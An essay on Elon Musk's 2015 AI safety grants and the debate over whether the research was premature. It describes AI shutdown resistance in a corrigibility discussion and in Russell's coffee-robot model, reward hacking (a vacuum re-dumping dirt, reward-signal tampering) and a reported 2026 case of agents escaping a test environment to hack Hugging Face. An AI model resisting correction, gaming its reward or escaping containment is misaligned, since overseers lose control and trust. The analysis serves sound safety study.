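# Elon Musk's 2015 grants for AI safety research, and whether such research was premature

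## The gift, the 37 projects and what counted as long-term research

In January 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a largely volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, for research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial. On 1 July FLI announced the 37 projects that would share the first round of grants. Some were about AI systems at least as capable as people, which nobody had yet built, and how to keep them safe and under control. Critics, including the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, argued that this work could not yet be productive and was premature, meaning that the same effort would do more good later or elsewhere. Supporters replied that hardly anyone was doing the work and that it had to start early. The grants also funded a good deal of other research, so the dispute is far more relevant to some grants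 than to others.

### The conference, the letter and the pledge

The programme grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), paid for it, and 79 people took part, according to FLI's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015). They included founders of the AI company DeepMind, economists, lawyers and several people who already worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The organisers did not admit the press. The timetable in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) had sessions on the labour market, on law and ethics, and on how and when anyone might create human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Musk spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI able to improve AI would soon far surpass human ability.

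The participants helped to produce two documents, an open letter and a longer paper on research priorities. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. The page that carries the letter's text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now gives the count as 11,251. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning. The letter calls for more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and its central claim is that some of this research could begin at once. It does not mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly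 all intellectual work, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer wanted research on superintelligence in 2015.

Musk nevertheless gave the signatures as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said on 15 January, in a statement reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). CSER (2015) announced the same day that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

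### Near-term and long-term research

The paper on priorities became the basis of the grants programme, and the division between near-term and long-term research comes from it. Its authors were a Berkeley computer scientist, an Oxford researcher on superintelligence and the physicist who was FLI's president. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, put under "short-term" the failures and social effects of AI systems that already exist or soon will. That takes in unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, along with four technical problems:

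- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets them does not misbehave anyway;
- security against manipulation by outsiders;
- control by people once the system is running.

A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof can be correct but useless, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates this problem of validity. Suppose ψ requires the machine to pick up as much dirt as possible, when it should require a clean floor. If the machine can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again.

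The long-term part of the paper revisits the same four technical problems for systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. The standard example is shutdown. A system that always picks the actions most likely to complete its task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because the task will probably stay unfinished once it is off. For the same reason, it will resist being given a different task. It doesn't need to be programmed with a wish to survive. Researchers call a system without this resistance "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues suggested looking for utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes, which the system tries to maximise) that would make a system indifferent to being switched off.

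This division therefore depends more on the system's capability than on the topic. A vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal is a nuisance that its owner can unplug, but a far more capable machine with an equally bad goal might prevent anyone from unplugging it. The paper also classes as "long-term" most of what people now call alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend), on the grounds that nobody could write out human preferences in full for a system that acts across many domains.

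The Future of Life Institute (FLI) distinguished less sharply between long-term and near-term research in its call for proposals. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) promised priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could meet this condition by studying advanced AI directly, or by studying a near-term problem whose solution looked like a first step towards a long-term one. The second option left room for many projects on the AI of 2015.

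### The money

Published totals for the programme differ, but most are consistent with one another. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set aside about $6 million of Musk's gift for the first round and kept $4 million for later. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. This brought the whole programme to $11.2 million, which is why FLI titled its press release *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The first round had just under $7.2 million to spend, close to the $7.1 million that FLI reported as awarded.

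The awards itemised in FLI's annual report add up to $6,704,830, less than the announced total, and FLI's current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The listed amounts were recommendations, and FLI reviewed every multi-year grant annually. FLI warned applicants in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) that it would probably end some grants early and reduce others. Such cuts might explain the $6.5 million figure, but not the gap of about $400,000 between the announced and itemised totals, since both appear in the same annual report. The amounts below are the itemised ones.

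Under the terms of Musk's gift, FLI had to pay out $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support and generally wanted equal sums each year. If the panel spent part of the first year's $2 million on one-year projects, some of the money for later years would be left over. Open Philanthropy avoided this problem by paying for shorter projects and persuading many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period. It mainly wanted the young field's first open competition to go well. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), it estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants.

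### The selection

FLI issued its call on 22 January and wanted first proposals by 1 March, a short deadline for academics. *AI grant results* (Tegmark 2015) reports that FLI still received about 300 applications, for a total of about $100 million. Each first-round proposal was a summary of 300 to 500 words with a rough budget and a curriculum vitae. Expert reviewers, mostly professors of AI, law and economics, screened these, and FLI kept their names confidential. FLI then invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards. About one in eight of all applicants got a grant, as did about half of those who reached the second round.

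FLI judged proposals by expected good per dollar. It wanted to fund work that the usual public funders and companies would pass over because it was speculative or looked too far ahead, and FLI said in advance that it would reject existing research under a new label. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy had the impression that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

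Many of the winners had been at the San Juan conference. The conference photograph shows 13 of the 37 people who went on to lead funded projects, and three of them (Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman) had served on the organising committee. The field was so small that the people who drew up the agenda were bound to be among those best placed to work on it, but this overlap made the competition less of an outside test of the agenda than 300 applications might suggest.

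FLI's advice to finalists about budgets probably did some harm. Its call for proposals had described project grants of $100,000 to $500,000. Between the rounds, on the advice of its AI reviewers, FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that a long proposal might not be worth writing for so little money. Those applicants stayed in, but some with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why few of the winning projects involved deep learning.

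Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had already produced the large advances in image and speech recognition, and the leading AI systems of the following decade all depend on it. It is the stated subject of only two of the published project summaries. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to work out when a deep network's answer is likely to be wrong, and Kaj Sotala received $20,000 to study whether such networks could learn moral concepts. The two grants made up about 2 per cent of the money.

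### The 37 awards

The table sorts the awards by their published summaries. It counts research on learning human values as long-term because Russell and colleagues listed it that way.

| Kind of work | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term: technical research | 9 | $1,271,739 | 19% |
| Long-term: forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | 4% |
| Long-term: policy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
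| Near-term: technical research | 14 | $2,535,144 | 38% |
| Near-term: law, ethics and economics | 5 | $655,210 | 10% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

The largest award by far, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. Its researchers were to work out what governments and companies should do about AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains. They were to do this before such AI existed, because the safety measures might take decades to put in place.

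Russell's $342,727 was the largest of the ordinary project grants. It built on inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a program watches someone act and infers their goals. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* proposed turning this into a cooperative game between a human and a machine. It also proposed allowing for human limitations, since people may care about curing cancer even though they have not yet done it. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a related problem. The usual algorithms assume that people choose optimally, so a program that watches a procrastinator may infer that they like missing deadlines.

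Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study how a machine could follow its operator's wishes without consulting the operator at every step. He proposed that the system act on a prediction of what the operator would have done if involved. He recognized that the prediction might be wrong, and that the operator might be unable to judge a matter too complex for an unaided person. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had studied superintelligence for years, received $250,000 for mathematical toy models, including models of corrigible agents. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to work on a problem about machines that rewrite themselves. Such a machine should trust its successor only if it can prove the successor safe. An inconsistent proof system could "prove" any action safe, but by Gödel's second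 incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency.

The forecasting grants were small. AI Impacts, a project that Katja Grace ran at MIRI, received $49,310 to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, partly by comparing the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers and looking for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. FLI gave Owen Cotton-Barratt in Oxford $119,670 to model whether safety researchers should work on near or distant problems, a question that FLI's critics were already raising.

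Most of the near-term technical grants dealt with reliability. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who was president of the main association of AI researchers, received $200,000 for systems that detect situations their designers did not anticipate. Such a system would first rule out unsafe actions, asking a person for help if necessary, and only then look for the most rewarding one. Heather Roff at the University of Denver received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" over weapons requires and to compile a public database of semi-autonomous weapons. In her summary, she called the issue already pressing.

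Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford, received $76,318 to study taxation during the transition to a fully automated economy. As more people were left without work, supporting them would require taxes that discourage those still working. Webb was looking as far ahead as Bostrom, but his project is counted among the near-term awards because it dealt with how to share the gains from AI, not how to keep AI under control.

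By this sorting, long-term research received 14 of the 37 awards and $3.07 million, or 46 per cent of the money. Almost half of that went to Bostrom's centre. Among the 32 ordinary projects, long-term work received a third of the money. The long-term projects in this group were smaller, averaging about $120,000 against $168,000 for the near-term ones, and seven of the ten grants below $100,000 were long-term.

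The line between long-term and other research is not sharp. Open Philanthropy thought work on transparency, robustness to changes of context and calibrated uncertainty was especially promising for advanced AI, though with low confidence. If Dietterich's project and four similar ones count as first steps towards long-term safety, which the call for proposals allowed, the long-term share rises to 59 per cent. But the objection that the research was premature applies most strongly to projects that tried to solve the technical problems of controlling AI that did not yet exist. Nine projects did this and received $1.27 million, less than a fifth of the total.

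## The argument that the research was premature

The best-known statement of this argument comes from an interview Andrew Ng gave in February 2015, a month after Musk's pledge. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise the planet one day and find it crowded and polluted, he said, but working on that now would not be productive. He thought evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

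The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not yet chosen any projects, and Ng did not mention the grants. He was also explaining his own choice of work more than telling others what to do. A year later he said he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

Ng claimed in the interview that the danger is hundreds of years away, that nobody can yet do anything useful about it, and that the effect of AI on jobs is a bigger worry. If nobody could do useful work on controlling superintelligence, then the nine technical projects that tried wasted their $1.27 million, however near the danger was. Distance alone would not show that the money was wasted, because a far-off problem may still take a long time to solve. Distance matters mainly as a reason to think useful work is impossible,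 since people know less about the design of a machine the further off it is, and Ng used it that way. The claim about jobs counts against a grant only if the money or attention would otherwise have gone to a problem like unemployment.

### The distance to human-level AI

Ng based his forecast on how differently machines and people learn. English-to-Chinese translation programs had been trained on nearly all the world's parallel texts, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. The Go program AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions, he said, while a student preparing for an exam such as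 the SAT has far less material.

The observation has held up better than the forecast, since language models still need vastly more text than a person does but have become very capable anyway. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that by August 2026 Ng himself was saying that training on the public internet can make a model good at anything from the SAT to cyberattacks.

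Etzioni also asked his colleagues. In March 2016 the main association of AI researchers sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who hold that rank for long and significant work in the field. The question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied:

| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of replies |
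|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. His survey could not show this because it had not asked about a threat, as Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out. Bostrom had asked about this in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey while holding one of the FLI grants. Dafoe and Russell (2016) remarked in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the headline could just as well have been that 75 per cent of experts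 thought superintelligence inevitable. The results also do not support Ng's "hundreds of years", because "more than 25 years" covers 2045 as well as the year 3000. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said of the remaining differences that "time will tell".

Dafoe and Russell argued mainly that the case for early work never depended on superintelligence being close. Bostrom says so explicitly in his book, and people do not ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. They also warned against confident forecasts. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.

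Rutherford is a good example of an expert who was too sure, but with hindsight one could also choose fusion power, which has taken much longer than its supporters expected. The case also gives Russell less support on whether early safety work is possible. The first reactor started up in December 1942, and its builders designed its control rods after Szilard had his idea. A reactor-safety researcher in 1932 would have had very little to work on.

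The state of AI in late 2026 makes it hard to believe that the danger is centuries away. Forlini (2026) recounts in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in July OpenAI's agents, which were meant to stay inside a closed test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Researchers at the University of Toronto reported a cheap computer worm, built on language models, that finds new security flaws as it spreads. Some people expected progress on this scale. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list that Scott Alexander compiled in 2015 for his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes a prediction by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened".

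Etzioni later suggested his own warning signs that human-level AI was near. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a sentence in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered these schemas, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

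Ng has shortened his forecast without changing his conclusion. In March 2026 he put human-level AI decades away, according to the headline of QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). In August he said that people have a great deal of context from their lives and work that AI lacks, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to close the gap "for many decades". In September he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. Newport (2026) similarly argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence, if possible at all, is many technical innovations away and that larger language models will not be nearly enough.

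But Ng's change of forecast from centuries to decades weakens the argument that the research was premature. Bostrom's policy centre won its grant by arguing that safety measures might themselves take decades to put in place. Russell also objected to the comparison with Mars on the grounds that nobody is moving billions of people there, whereas companies are spending heavily on more capable AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he suggested a closer parallel, a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they arrived.

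### Whether useful work was possible

Even if human-level AI was only decades away, the research would have been premature if nobody in 2015 knew enough about future systems to study them. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers that Slate Star Codex discussed, 63 per cent rated AI safety research at that time as less valuable than other work in the field.

Commenters on Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, compared the research to Alan Turing trying to solve computer hacking in 1945. Turing might have told people to lock up their punch cards where German spies could not read them, and research on superintelligence in 2015 might one day look just as quaint. In his 2015 reply, Alexander gave a probability of more than 95 per cent to each step of the argument that human survival would eventually depend on the goals of AI, but only about 50 per cent to the claim that useful research was already possible.

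The thought experiment is less one-sided given what people knew in 1945, because an early start could settle part of the problem. That September the mathematician Claude Shannon finished a classified report on cryptography, in which he proved that a cipher can be perfectly secret only if its key is at least as long as the message. This holds on any computer built since. But the proof doesn't help against the software bugs that hackers usually exploit, which now cause most of the trouble and which nobody could have studied before there was much software.

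The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received one of the grants, has used a counterexample from rocketry. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

where Δv is the speed a rocket can gain, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass with full and empty tanks. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of roughly 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. A gunpowder rocket, with an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre per second, would have to weigh some 12,000 times as much full as empty. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, at about 4.4 kilometres per second, the ratio drops to between 8 and 9. Tsiolkovsky could therefore recommend liquid fuel 54 years before the first satellite, when nobody could build the rocket.

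Tsiolkovsky derived his rocket equation from the conservation of momentum, which he had from Newton. A critic can fairly ask what comparable principle would apply to every capable AI system. Without one, theorists in 2015 might have had nothing to derive their results from.

Alexander answered that some problems affect broad classes of systems whatever their design. For example, the designers of any program that learns by increasing a reward signal intend the signal to measure success at a task, such as curing cancer. But if the program becomes capable enough to reach the mechanism that produces the signal, it can set the signal to the maximum and get more reward than the task would ever bring. Similarly, some patients with electrodes in the reward centres of the brain have pressed the stimulation button thousands of times an hour. Alexander also remembered an experiment, though he could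 not find the source, that bred computer programs by scoring them and ended up with programs that hacked the score.

Alexander said he would be extremely surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) nor formal mathematical decision-making. He was right about reinforcement learning, which developers now use as part of training the leading language models. He did not expect anyone in 2015 to write a conscience for an AI of 2075. He compared the research to the theory of relativity, which established the light-speed limit long before anyone could build a ship fast enough for it to matter. If engineers one day needed such a ship in a hurry, they would at least not have to start by arguing about basic physics. This is a good case for identifying problems early but a weaker one for expecting solutions, and Alexander admitted that the few answers so far were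 at a much lower level than the big questions.

Yann LeCun, who signed the 2015 open letter and was later Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued against early safety work for years. According to a commenter in the 2015 forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he accepted that there would be important issues once human-level AI was near, but wanted people to discuss them without acting yet. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him likening work on aligning superhuman AI to worrying about "turbojet engine safety in 1920". He expects engineers to make AI safe as they did aircraft, by refining it step by step. When a researcher leaving OpenAI called in May 2024 for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that the field first needed the hint of a design for "a system smarter than a house cat", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says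 Meta Senior Research*.

LeCun's comparison, unlike Ng's, depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. He grants that getting AI slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aircraft have, but says that it will not wipe out humanity. If he is right, safety research can wait, because engineers can study each accident and improve the next design. Alexander was worried about systems that behave well until they are too capable for anyone to stop, when it would be too late to learn from accidents. The history of aviation cannot show which kind of failure to expect from AI, because aircraft do not try to stop engineers from correcting them.

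### Present harms and distraction

In 2016, Ng wrote in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", when job loss was a real problem. He made the case more fully in December 2023, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He argued that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI, and that dramatic worries may keep them from dealing with products that are actually risky. He also said that some students were avoiding the field because they did not want to contribute to human extinction, and that large companies had an interest in spreading fear because the resulting regulations would keep out new competitors.

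This argument works even if human-level AI is close and researchers can usefully study it. It requires only that attention is limited and that talk of extinction draws it away from duller problems. That is plausible, since even Ng's interview appeared under a headline about killer robots and discussed jobs only near the end.

The objection that long-term research distracts from present problems is much less convincing when applied to the grants. The same programme paid for Michael Webb's work on taxing an automated economy and Heather Roff's on human control of weapons, and near-term research received slightly more money than long-term research did. The sums were also too small to deprive other fields of funding. Alexander observed in 2015 that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as humanity had ever spent on AI risk. Lawmakers can also address both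 near-term and long-term risks. Constantin points out that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act covers cyberattacks, accidents in critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI, though it is easier to list risks together than to give each enough staff and time.

Ng has also changed his mind about unemployment, the harm he wanted people to attend to first. In 2016 he predicted that AI would "replace jobs in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income, or paying people to study. In *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, published in May 2026, he called stories of mass unemployment "irresponsible and damaging", citing strong hiring of software engineers and an American unemployment rate of 4.3 per cent. He may well be right. But by his present account, a funder who followed his advice in 2015 would have moved money from one exaggerated fear, superintelligence, to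 another, unemployment.

### Malice and mistaken goals

Ng said in 2015 that he saw no path for existing software to "turn evil", and that most people he talked to did not think the field was on its way to sentience or consciousness. The researchers he was answering were mostly concerned with a different risk. Dafoe and Russell feared a system that is more intelligent than the people who set its objectives and pursues those objectives in unpredictable and perhaps irreversible ways. They wrote that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness".

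LeCun (2019) raised a related objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that AI never had to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. Russell replied with a toy model of the shutdown problem, quoted in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The coffee is worth 1, and the chance of being switched off is p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so even without hatred or a survival instinct, the robot does best by pressing the button whenever p is above zero.

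The result depends on the robot being rewarded only for coffee. If harming the person reduces the robot's reward by c, the robot presses only when p is greater than c. The difficulty is then to include everything people care about in the robot's goal, which was roughly what Russell's own grant was for.

LeCun's comments on the Hugging Face hack show how narrow the disagreement has become. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that their closed environments were "leaky and horribly designed", and that he had "zero concerns" because such incidents are entirely preventable. Geoffrey Hinton had described the same kind of behaviour a few days earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that an AI pursuing any goal people give it may arrive at subgoals that involve getting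 rid of people. Both men describe machines that carry out their instructions with results nobody wanted, but they disagree about whether ordinary engineering can prevent this as the machines improve.

Ng's 2015 argument is much weaker if the danger is software that pursues a badly chosen goal rather than software that turns "evil". Software with badly chosen goals already existed, so there was a path from the software of the day to the danger, and researchers had something to study. His forecast of hundreds of years does not depend on malice, but it is the part of his argument that has held up least well.

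In his 2023 statement Ng did address mistaken goals. He imagined an AI that is told to cut carbon emissions and decides to wipe out humanity, and he multiplied three rough estimates for the next 100 years:

- less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading system adopts such a goal;
- less than 1 in 100 that other AI systems fail to notice or stop it;
- less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone.

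The product is one in ten million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. He justified the first estimate by saying that AI systems are already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. But a system can know this and still act otherwise, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company. The second estimate assumes that one leading system has already gone wrong. If rival companies train their systems in similar ways, the others may well have the same fault. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent over the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). That is at least a million times Ng's figure, for a period one-tenth as long.

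## The argument that the research was neglected and could not wait

Supporters of the grants made two claims that are often conflated. The first was that so few people worked on the safety of advanced AI in 2015 that extra money would be unusually useful. The second was that delay would do harm that later funding could not undo. The first can be true without the second. Hardly anyone studies overpopulation on Mars, for example, but neglecting it does no harm. Both claims also depend on useful research already being possible, and Scott Alexander had argued, against Andrew Ng, that it was.

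### How small the field was

Seb Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from superintelligence. His estimates, in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), are $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. Two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spent almost all of the 2014 total. Farquhar assumed that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent none of their grants in 2015 and 37 per cent in 2016, which would make the grants more than a third of the field's spending in 2016.

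Farquhar left out mainstream computer science on topics such as verification because he could not easily judge its relevance or find its budgets. If some of that work helps with advanced AI, his figures make the field look more neglected than it was.

A total for 2025 or 2026 would have to include the safety teams inside AI companies, which rarely publish their budgets. But single programmes now have more funding than the whole field had in 2015. By early 2026 the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, had £27 million for alignment research. That is more than ten times Farquhar's figure for 2015, though it is the programme's total rather than one year's spending. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for a group of 11 grantees.

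Extra money usually does more good in a small field, because researchers tend to take up the most promising problems first. A common simplification is that every doubling of spending is worth the same. Going from $3 million to $6 million then brings as much progress as going from $30 million to $60 million, so an extra dollar does ten times as much in the smaller field. Under this assumption, progress grows with the logarithm of spending, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to spending.

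This assumes that early work stays relevant. If nine-tenths of the work done in 2015 turns out to address the wrong problems, a dollar spent then does no more good than one spent later, when the field is ten times the size. The simplification also favours early spending only if x is a single year's spending. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) defines x as everything anyone will spend before the solution is needed. A dollar spent in 2015 then does the same good as one spent in 2025, because both add to the same total. So neglect was a reason to fund AI safety at some point, but not by itself a reason to do so in 2015.

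Researchers asked the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for about $100 million, some 30 times what the field spent that year. However, Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than it had expected from FLI's poll of reviewers, so the field may have been short of good projects as well as money.

Many AI researchers agreed that safety deserved more attention. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, 48 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 12 per cent wanted less. The share wanting more rose to 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. But the question covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, including near-term work. In the same 2016 survey, the 63 per cent who rated safety research as less valuable than other work were answering a narrower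 question, about highly capable AI with badly chosen goals, so a researcher could consistently want more safety research and think that work on this problem could wait.

### Which work should come first

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a small research group at Oxford, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the university, asked which kinds of work on risks to humanity's survival should come early and which late.

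His reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", our poor view of distant problems. He imagined someone who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that a different risk mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Someone who starts later knows more and has better tools.

Ord set four considerations against this:

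- **Course setting** is working out what to work on. The earlier people correct a mistaken direction, the less effort they waste.
- **Self-improvement** is any lasting gain in ability, such as a degree, which pays off for longer at the start of a career than near its end.
- **Growth** is work that brings in more people or money. Ord thought that an early hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.
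- **Serial depth** is the number of steps that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. If research has many such steps, hiring more people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. Serial depth is also the only one of the four considerations that favours starting the direct research early, while the other three favour preparing for it.

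Surveys at the time put an even chance of human-level AI at around 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. Over such a period, Ord thought, research on a specific problem could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. Suppose that a funder in 2014 spends a share x of its money on growth and the rest on direct research. Early spending matches waiting when

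10x + 0.1(1 − x) = 1

which gives x = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A funder who spends more than that on growth does better than one who waits, even though nine-tenths of the value of its direct research is lost.

The result depends heavily on whether the $1.5 million grant for Nick Bostrom's policy centre counts as spending on growth. FLI spent about 7 per cent of its money on conferences and education, and if only that counts, the programme is worth 0.76 times as much as waiting. If the centre counts too, the share is 29 per cent and the programme is worth nearly three times as much as waiting.

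The calculation also depends on two numbers that Ord offered only as plausible. If growth work is worth three times as much as later research, rather than ten, the share needed rises from 9 to 31 per cent. The calculation ignores the chance that human-level AI arrives before the later research happens, which would make waiting worthless. It also treats research and growth as separate things to fund, although graduate students mostly enter a field by doing research in it. Ord recognised this, writing that early research might be necessary to find out whether a risk was real, to make the subject respectable among academics or to keep donors interested. But he counted those benefits as course setting and growth, so on his account they were the main reason to fund direct research early.

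### Building a field

Open Philanthropy justified its contribution on similar grounds. It saw the competition as a way to bring mainstream academics into the subject, and it worried that turning away talented applicants would put them off for good. It thought some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere, which reduces the difference the grants made. It did not consider this a major concern, because it also valued the indirect benefits to the field.

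Open Philanthropy accepted much of the critics' point about ignorance, writing that it would be "premature to have confident expectations" about which research directions would matter once AI became dangerous. Ng had taken similar ignorance as a reason to work on something else, but Open Philanthropy took it as a reason to support people from many backgrounds and see which approaches worked. It said the most significant risk was that the research would not be useful for AI safety.

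Its sister organisation, the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered the timing more directly. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) warns that others may do the most important work once the dangers are closer and easier to understand, which would make early efforts redundant. But it may be important to have a mature field of safety researchers years before advanced AI exists, and building one could take a long time. This is a better argument for starting early than neglect alone, because a later funder with plenty of money may still be unable to find experienced people to hire.

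But the argument is also hard to test. Almost any research grant brings someone into a field, and Open Philanthropy did not expect to know with confidence whether the projects were succeeding, though it later published an evaluation. The argument also does not favour long-term projects in particular, since a near-term project on reliability, led by a respected professor, might have drawn in more capable students than a paper on superintelligence.

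### Reasons not to wait for better models

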